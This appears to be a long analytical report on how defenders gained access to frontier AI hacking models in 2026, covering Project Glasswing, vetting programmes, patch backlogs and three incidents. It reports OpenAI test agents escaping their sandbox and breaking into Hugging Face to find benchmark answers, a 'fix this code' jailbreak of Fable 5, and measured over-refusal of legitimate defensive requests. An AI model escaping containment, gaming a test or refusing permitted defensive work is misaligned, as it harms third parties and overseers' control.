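In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) described a researcher's more elaborate workflow, which reproduced Mythos findings and discovered new flaws using Opus 4.6, the smaller Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. This is stronger evidence for Fort's general view than his original test, because the workflow had to search for the flaws.

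People still disagree about what this shows about Mythos. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a discussion on LessWrong, a critic objects that Fort's original comparison relied on code snippets and hints. Fort replies that the critic is confusing toy experiments with AISLE's real system, which he says has matched and sometimes beaten Mythos at finding new flaws. Both points seem fair. The snippet test greatly exaggerates what a small model can do alone, but a security company with a good system can do a lot with publicly available models.

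Anthropic gave similar advice in a post quoted by *Claude Mythos preview* (2026). It told defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start using public models immediately, because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked. It added that Mythos Preview finds more flaws and more serious ones.

### Copies, money, time and local knowledge

Most of these tests compare models run the same number of times, but a defender with a cheap model can run it more often. If one run finds a flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

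1 − (1 − p)^n

Qwen3-32B found the FreeBSD flaw in one of three runs. If that is its true rate, it would have a 91% chance of finding the flaw at least once in six runs.

Running the same model again helps only if its misses are random. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs, even when given only the faulty function, so eight more runs would probably not have found it. A team that uses two older models from different companies may miss less than one that runs either model twice. On whole files, Qwen 3.6-plus did best on the OpenBSD flaw and poorly on the FreeBSD one, while Opus 4.6 did the reverse.

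Extra runs also produce extra false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of FreeBSD's 35,000 kernel files in one run, someone has to deal with 350 false reports. A large company can pay people or use stronger models to go through them, but a volunteer maintainer may give up.

Price also affects the comparison. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. Fort puts the price of GPT-OSS-120b at about one six-hundredth that of Mythos. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Glasswing partners found many flaws with it, but they had up to $100 million in credits to spend.

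The tests provide less evidence about time pressure. Cheng and colleagues gave each model two hours per exploit, with no attack underway on the defender's systems. A slow, cheap scan is fine for a company checking its code before a release. During a break-in, the same company may have time for only one or two attempts, so the better model's higher first-try success rate matters much more. No one was actively defending the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, so those results can't show how a defender with a weaker model would do against a live attack.

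A security team also has information about its own systems that the models in these tests lacked, such as which parts of a program handle data from strangers, which parts have caused trouble before, and which machines it can't do without. The team can use this to point an older model at the code most worth checking. That can recover some of the advantage that Semgrep's models got from seeing only the faulty function, but not all of it, because the team doesn't know in advance which function is faulty. An outside evaluator testing another company's AI has much less of this information, so using a weaker model is probably a bigger handicap for the evaluator.

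## Programmes that give defenders early access, and how far they reach

A developer can give some defenders a new model before attackers can use it, so that those defenders don't have to rely on an older one. This is called differential access. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term in a May 2025 report, and that they meant it to cover more than who gets a model first. They want defenders to be able to do as much more with AI than attackers as possible, which means keeping dangerous abilities from attackers and actively helping defenders use those abilities.

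Their 2025 report gives developers three options, which get stricter as models get better at hacking.

- The developer can promote access, by opening the model to everyone or by encouraging defenders to adopt it. This suits models with modest hacking skills.
- It can manage access, by giving some users more freedom than others. The maker of an operating system might get the model with minimal safeguards. A small security firm could use it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would have the ordinary safeguards.
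- It can deny access by default and make exceptions for a few carefully vetted defenders. The report reserves this for models that would, for example, give a criminal gang the abilities of a state.

To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's skill in each area of hacking from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then considers how much harm an attack on each defender would do, and whether that defender could use the model well and keep it secure. A water utility is a hard case because an attack on it could be very harmful, but it may have hardly any security staff. The report suggests giving priority to software suppliers and security firms, whose work protects organisations like this.

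Even the strictest option can help many people. In one of the report's example schemes, an operator such as a government keeps sole access to the model and uses it to run test attacks on other organisations' systems on their behalf. The report warns against shutting out defenders altogether, because attackers might steal the model, build their own, or use an open-weight one that is only slightly less capable.

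### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing closely resembles another of these schemes, in which a developer gives early access to a small, trusted group whose software many others depend on. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which they had suggested for such a group, all became Glasswing partners.

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, most of them large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview.

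Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the June expansion, which added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The expansion brought in more power, water and healthcare organisations, which had been scarce in the first group. Anthropic picked organisations whose code was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

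That made about 200 organisations. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws had a high or critical rating.

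### How many of the flaws have patches

These figures count the flaws people have found, whether or not they have fixed them. A detailed record of fixes exists for Anthropic's open-source scans, which are separate from the partners' work on their own code. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of them (14%) had patches.

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard covering flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's totals in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic last updated the dashboard's totals on 2 November.

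| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reported flaws with patches doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while the number of known patches rose by a little over three a day.

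By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but maintainers had received reports of only 5,087. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flagged flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone on to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly, without this independent check, so some of them may be false alarms.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

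The first reason no longer explains much, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch in November, more than five months later.

The patch count is also an imperfect measure of what the scans have achieved. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. The security company VulnCheck found several cases where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, so the maintainers may have found those flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else.

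Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, even though it then ran on Opus 4.7, a public model. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can repair their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw. For these repairs, having people available to do the work seems to have mattered more than access to the strongest model.

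### The August changes

Glasswing partners can prompt Mythos directly, so Anthropic has to trust each new partner not to misuse the model or let anyone else do so. On 21 August, Anthropic announced four changes, two of which extended output-only access.

The first was to build Mythos 5 into security products that defenders already use. For example, a hospital's security software might respond to an alert by giving Mythos a fixed task and getting back a result, such as a suggested patch. The hospital's staff see the patch but can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic and the product's maker also check that the model stays within its task.

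The second change was to run Claude Security's scans on Mythos 5. Customers on Claude's enterprise plans could use these scans without a separate add-on, paying for them as ordinary usage. But customers who want AI help in carrying out a suggested fix have to use whichever models they already have, so a company might find a flaw with Mythos and repair it with a weaker model.

Anthropic intends these scans for code that the customer owns. This condition matters because a list of flaws in someone else's program would help an attacker even without a working exploit.

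The third change was a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. It supports patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants.

Credits are most useful for work that AI can do. A project that lacks people to review patches would probably prefer money. Anthropic had earlier donated a total of $4 million to open-source security organisations.

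Anthropic promised to add Mythos, its strongest model, to its verification programme. Until then, the programme had relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, so approved security teams could do more with those models but couldn't use Mythos.

### Vetting defenders for direct access

Anthropic kept that promise on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The conditions below come from its applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

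| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

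Anthropic says existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. New applicants for this tier must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews them with the US government.

An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a paid Claude plan and a government photo ID. A penetration-testing firm needs stronger evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without such evidence can instead show that they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and have done relevant work in the past 12 months. Anthropic normally keeps data on how members use the models so it can look for misuse.

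Approval doesn't always bring immediate access. In larger organisations, an administrator usually has to assign access to the right people, and those who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Red Team reviews have been taking longer than two weeks because so many firms have applied. The filters may block some permitted work even for approved users.

Security firms need separate approval to use the models for clients. With that approval, they can have their own staff do the work and give the client the finished result, or sell a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. A town council with no security staff could therefore benefit from Mythos without applying for access, if it can afford a firm that offers such a service.

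### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI also has three levels of access, set out in May in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders in the Trusted Access for Cyber programme get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the least.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site has a vulnerable version. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server on which to test it. If the user then asks to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

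OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and it isn't meant to be much better at hacking. For people who could already get a strong model, OpenAI's programme reduced the lag in what they were allowed to do with it. Glasswing also gave its partners a model much more capable than anything Anthropic then sold to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic vet users in broadly similar ways. Both verify identities, watch for misuse and require better account security for more permissive access. Both also keep some limits for approved users. For example, OpenAI's trusted access still blocks stealing credentials and breaking into third parties' systems, and Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

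The programmes differed more in whom they admitted, at least at first. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt describe OpenAI's programme as less restricted because it admitted independent security professionals as well as companies. Anthropic has since moved closer to this approach by letting individuals apply for Defense Access. An independent researcher who could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in May had to wait until October for a comparable way to get access to Mythos.

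### Who was left out or came late

Very few governments outside the United States got early access. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by April, and Anthropic later offered access to the EU. OpenAI decided to give the European Commission its cyber model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) objected in June that the rest of the world was still excluded.

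Glasswing expanded that month to organisations in more than 15 countries, and many of these organisations supply infrastructure to others. But the US export order of the same month barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic paused its rollout, as the R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes. Foreign defenders therefore had reason to doubt that they could rely on the models for their security, since they might lose access at short notice.

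Parts of the US government were also late. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt thought federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the early programmes than technology companies. Agencies also run software the government developed for itself, which Glasswing's work on commercial and open-source programs doesn't cover. The government has the main responsibility for fixing that software.

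Ee and Kraprayoon are more worried about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run critical systems with too few security staff. They think many of these organisations have escaped attack mainly because skilled human attackers are scarce. Cheap AI attacks could quickly change that. Yet security companies have little incentive to build products for these organisations, which are a small market with widely differing needs.

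Anthropic began to address this in October with a programme for the people who protect the control systems behind power grids, water systems and transport. The programme offers them on-site engineers, Anthropic's models and research on threats (Anthropic, 2026). The engineers may be the most useful part for a utility that has nobody to set up an AI tool.

Many volunteer maintainers received Mythos's findings before they could use Mythos, so they had the extra work of checking reports and writing patches without the model that might have helped them do it. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and maintainers can apply for Defense Access. The scans are optional, which should help projects already struggling with their backlog.

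### Whether AI companies should choose the defenders

Critics object to letting AI companies decide who gets protected first. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the companies know too little about the threat to choose well. The government holds classified intelligence about likely attacks and knows which software its own agencies depend on. A company can tell that a widely used program is important, but may miss an obscure one that the military can't do without.

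Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted access in some cases but acknowledge that it divides defenders into those with access and those without. Restricting access also makes a developer's claims hard to check, because most outsiders can't try the model. The R Street Institute thinks there is a better strategy than limiting the leading tools to certain tiers of users. It argues that AI hasn't changed the basic job of security, which is to find and patch flaws before attackers use them. On this view, a programme that keeps good tools from most defenders hinders that work.

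The argument against wider access is that attackers would benefit too, and the R Street Institute agrees that powerful models in their hands could pose profound risks. An attacker with unrestricted access to Mythos could have searched for the same flaws as Glasswing's partners, and would not have had to wait for anyone to review the findings or write a patch.

The case for early access depends partly on how long the head start lasts. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, China will by most assessments develop similar abilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Criminals may have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. A head start of several months is very useful to a company that can patch its software in weeks, but much less useful to a hospital that has to wait for its suppliers to provide a fix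 and then find a safe time to install it.

Restricting access also makes the few who have it attractive targets. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that the programmes are only as secure as the developer, its contractors and each partner. Adding another small utility to a programme might therefore help that utility but make misuse more likely overall.

Output-only access avoids part of this conflict and seems well suited to repairing software. But it does little for overseers, who can't learn how a model behaves under pressure by reading the patches it writes.

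The US government helps review Specialized Access, which partly addresses the objection that companies alone decide who gets access. But this also gives the government more influence over which foreign defenders get the fullest access, so it is unlikely to reassure the countries that felt excluded in June.

### How much defenders use what they can get

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt explain that to use a model for defence, an organisation with access still has to connect it to its own systems and change how its staff work, which takes expertise and a willingness to experiment. It also has to pay for the model, and they estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

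A hospital or utility also needs people who can supervise the tool and recognise when it's wrong. Ee and Kraprayoon think such organisations need time to build this experience, especially where regulation is heavy. Caution is understandable, given that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

Faster bug-finding at software companies can create more work for everyone who uses their products. Anthropic reported that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Installing the patches makes customers safer, but someone has to test the update first, and a utility may have to interrupt a service to install it.

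The most striking evidence of heavy use is defenders' own reports. Anthropic's figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey of a limited number of Glasswing partners, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. If that applied to the number of flaws, the total would be at least 645,000.

The survey is good evidence that some partners used the model a lot and that it helped them find many real flaws. But Anthropic had picked these partners for the importance of their software and given them free credits, and those with the most to report may have been the most eager to answer, so their results can't show how quickly an ordinary company or hospital would adopt the same tool. The 2,100 repairs with Claude Security come from a wider group of customers, but the share who used it can't be calculated without knowing how many had access.

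Reports that partners are using Mythos also don't show how much safer anyone has become, because a partner's customers may not have installed the fixes. Anthropic concluded in October that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. It had earlier advised people who run networks to test and install patches faster, require multi-factor authentication and keep thorough logs, all of which they can do without Mythos.

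## Three incidents of 2026 that tested defenders' AI tools

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and wasn't yet in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI had reduced several models' refusals to test them on ExploitGym, the set of past software flaws that Cheng and colleagues also used. The models escaped their isolated test environment and guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. They then used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break in and look for them.

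According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released publicly that month, played a smaller part. Criminals normally have to choose between a strong model that refuses to help with attacks and a weaker one that doesn't, but Hugging Face faced a strong internal model with few refusals left.

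### How a weaker model handled the investigation

AI helped Hugging Face detect the break-in. The company uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from daily noise in its security alerts, and it discovered the break-in by connecting several of these alerts (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Hugging Face could have responded to the intrusion sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July, reports that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack. The alerts weren't given a high enough priority, so nobody put them together while the attack was spreading. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, and the security team cut them off on Monday afternoon. A stronger model might have connected the alerts earlier, but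 Hugging Face's remedy was simpler. It now makes sure that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

The team then had to work out what the agents had done and which passwords and keys they had taken. It had a record of about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. One person would need about 290 hours to read the record at a minute per action. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

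Hugging Face first gave the work to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The team used the model to decode the agents' messages, build a tool for browsing their actions, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

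Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun this reconstruction by the time OpenAI made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that its models were behind the break-in.

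OpenAI had much better models than GLM-5.2 and still took longer to understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late May one OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how much this mattered. OpenAI had also left off some of the safeguards it uses for released models. Its access to the frontier system was of little help while nobody was using it on the problem.

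The agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's servers, and even with GLM-5.2, the team couldn't tell this code from real malware. It therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to SANS, a security training organisation whose former chief of research helped write a post-mortem of the incident.

Still, a model that was months behind the frontier in hacking was good enough for most of this job, because the team already knew about the break-in and had a record of what the intruder did. The team could also check many of the model's answers, since a wrongly decoded message is usually unreadable.

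Finding an intruder whom nobody has noticed is much harder. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log entries and asked them to find the malicious ones without any hints. The best model, Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. To qualify for unsupervised use, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every type of attacker behaviour. Opus 4.6 did so for 5 of 13 types, and the other four models did so for none. These models date from April or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but GLM-5.2's success in July is little evidence that it could have found the intrusion by itself.

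### Why safeguards confuse investigators with attackers

Hugging Face's problem was a lag in permitted use. Anyone could pay to use Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, but its filters hindered Hugging Face's work.

An investigator has to show the model the real attack commands and malicious code, and ask what they do. An attacker who wants to improve the same code sends nearly the same text. Someone cleaning up an infected computer and someone writing malware might both ask how a program survives a restart. The filter's only input is the conversation, and a user who claims to be an investigator may be lying.

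Developers also choose to block too much rather than too little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check Fable's conversations and block clearly dangerous requests as well as ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that someone who slips slightly past the classifiers will most likely reach only this harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected it to frustrate users.

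The filters can remove almost all of a model's hacking ability. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that Fable 5 scored zero on Anthropic's Firefox test and on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored over 80%.

### How often models refuse defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements. It covers 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were therefore legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 12.2% of them overall, though the rate depended heavily on the task. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%.

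| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused more often when the request said the work was authorised (21.8%) than when it didn't (11.6%).

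Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when making sensitive requests, which would explain some of this difference. To check, the researchers removed the statements of authorisation from the refused requests and resubmitted them. The refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to account for most of the difference. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

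The models' refusals depended on more than forbidden words. The researchers trained a program to predict which requests the models would refuse. Using the meaning of the whole request, it ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. That fell to 57%, hardly better than guessing, when it used only the suspicious words and the statements of authorisation.

The 12.2% is probably somewhat high as a measure of outright refusal, because it includes vague answers that avoided useful detail. It may be too low for a team in Hugging Face's position. The 2024 models didn't refuse any of the students' log analysis, but Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack commands, and current models have stricter filters for hacking.

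Fable 5's measured refusal rate varies widely between tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Endor Labs gave it 200 vulnerabilities to fix and got no safety refusals. The difference may be that a request to repair code looks more like ordinary programming than a direct question about an attack does. Anthropic says the filters switch users to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Box notes that security teams aren't typical users. A SANS researcher found that Fable switched to Opus 4.8 even for routine incident response and basic forensics.

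The filters have since become less intrusive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, Pogorelec reports. Anthropic measured this across its general apps and its coding tool. Most of their users aren't investigating break-ins, so an investigator who pastes in live malware may see much less improvement.

### The "safety penalty" and what to do about it

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) names the burden these refusals place on defenders. Bianco, who works for Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand when hours matter, while attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse. He thinks defenders could accept this a few months earlier because the best hosted models were so far ahead. Now the filters are stricter and open-weight models have closed most of the gap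 in reasoning, so defenders get little in return for putting up with the restrictions.

He is right about the work Hugging Face needed done. He is less convincing about finding new flaws or building exploits, where the best open-weight models were still months behind in mid-2026. Safeguards also limit attackers, because without them a criminal could use Fable's full abilities instead of settling for GLM-5.2. Hugging Face itself explicitly said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

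Bianco wants security teams to have the final say over what their AI may do, which he calls "operational sovereignty". In practice, this means tracking how often a model refuses requests and having another model ready that won't refuse them. Tracking takes little effort, and it would let a team find out whether refusals are a problem before an emergency.

Hugging Face recommends that the other model be an open-weight one that the team has tested and can run on its own machines. Besides avoiding refusals, this means a company doesn't have to send anyone else the logs from a break-in, which often contain working passwords.

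The main obstacles are hardware and skill. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, a news site. Hugging Face used a compressed version that stores most parameters in 4 bits, which still needs roughly 370 gigabytes of memory just to load. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough. That seems plausible, since each has 128 gigabytes, and a mid-sized company could afford them. Another reader asked whether a much smaller model would do, but nobody seems to have tested one on an attack like this.

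Hugging Face also had staff whose job is to run open-weight models. A hospital that downloads its first such model during an attack will probably lose more time than it saves, and SANS stresses that a fallback is useful only if the team has tried it beforehand. Some organisations refuse to use Chinese models and would have to accept a weaker one.

The main alternative is verified access to a hosted model. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the incident. A team with this access gets a much stronger model without buying hardware, but it has to apply in advance and send its logs to the developer. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its most basic tier within two days, which is about how long the agents were inside Hugging Face.

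A large security team should probably have both. A small organisation will more likely depend on a security firm, and could at least ask that firm what it does when its AI refuses. Another advantage of an open-weight model is that nobody can switch it off from outside.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

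The government cited national security. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes a description of their method by Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

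Anthropic states that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company tried the same thing on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it's correct, the trick gave an attacker nothing they couldn't already get from a free model.

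On 15 June, about 100 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The signatories included Moussouris, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, and the heads of several security companies. Some signatories sell products that benefit from better models, but they also know the work well.

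The government could reasonably have worried that people who got past the safeguards in three days would soon find a more serious way through. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such tricks. But *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Peter Swire, a law and security scholar who advised two US presidents, who believes that the real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models, and that export controls were simply the legal tool available. Swire thinks that banks and other critical infrastructure should scan their systems with the best AI, and that the United States weakens its own security if its allies can't do the same.

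Before the order, Fable 5 already passed most hacking questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, so a security team that wanted an exploit would have got the same answer with or without the order. Teams that used Fable 5 to write and repair code did lose a better tool, though they had barely started using it.

The organisations that had just received Mythos 5 probably lost more, because they could use its full abilities. Stokel-Walker illustrates the stakes with Mozilla, which had found 271 vulnerabilities for one Firefox release with the earlier Mythos Preview, compared with 22 for a previous release with Opus 4.6. Some early testers kept Mythos Preview during the ban, so they lost only the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other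 partners, including foreign ones.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

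Less than two weeks later, Fable refused requests for help from Hugging Face's investigators. The new classifier may not have caused the refusals, since the old one was strict too. But the episode left defenders with a more restrictive model than before, because of a request they have good reason to make. Willison and Moussouris both regard fixing security bugs as one of the most useful things a coding model can do.

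Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such tricks. One of its four criteria is how much more a trick lets a user do than existing tools allow. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would score very low. A government using such a scale might have asked for a better filter instead of shutting off the model, though nothing would oblige it to.

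The 18-day interruption was short compared with the 15 weeks the public had waited for a model of this class. Its lasting effect is that hospitals and foreign utilities now have to plan for losing their best tool overnight.

### The PHP flaws

Defenders did better in October. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to take control of a server without a password. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI called the problem "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

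*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several of the PHP bugs in 2024. The bugs were concerning, but they stayed in the code because nobody could see a way to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) confirms that a small team of maintainers knew. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks and told the PHP Foundation.

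This is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will write exploits. A model that only found bugs would have added little to what the maintainers had known for two years. They acted once someone proved that the bugs were dangerous. Other projects presumably have old reports of supposedly harmless bugs, and these are worth rechecking whenever a stronger model comes out.

News of the flaws spread before fixes were available, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them in the meantime. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) cautions that most of the downtime on 21 October came from owners taking their own sites offline, so it isn't evidence of hacking.

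*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and large numbers of attempts followed soon after the fixes were released. On 30 October, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of website hacks despite these attempts, although the headline of Ferreira's 4 November article still described the exploit as ravaging servers.

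Defenders' tools kept up here in the most important respect. As far as anyone knows, researchers using AI worked out how to exploit the flaws before criminals did. AI also helped defenders test the fixes. The close call at the end came from a leak, which a better model wouldn't have prevented.

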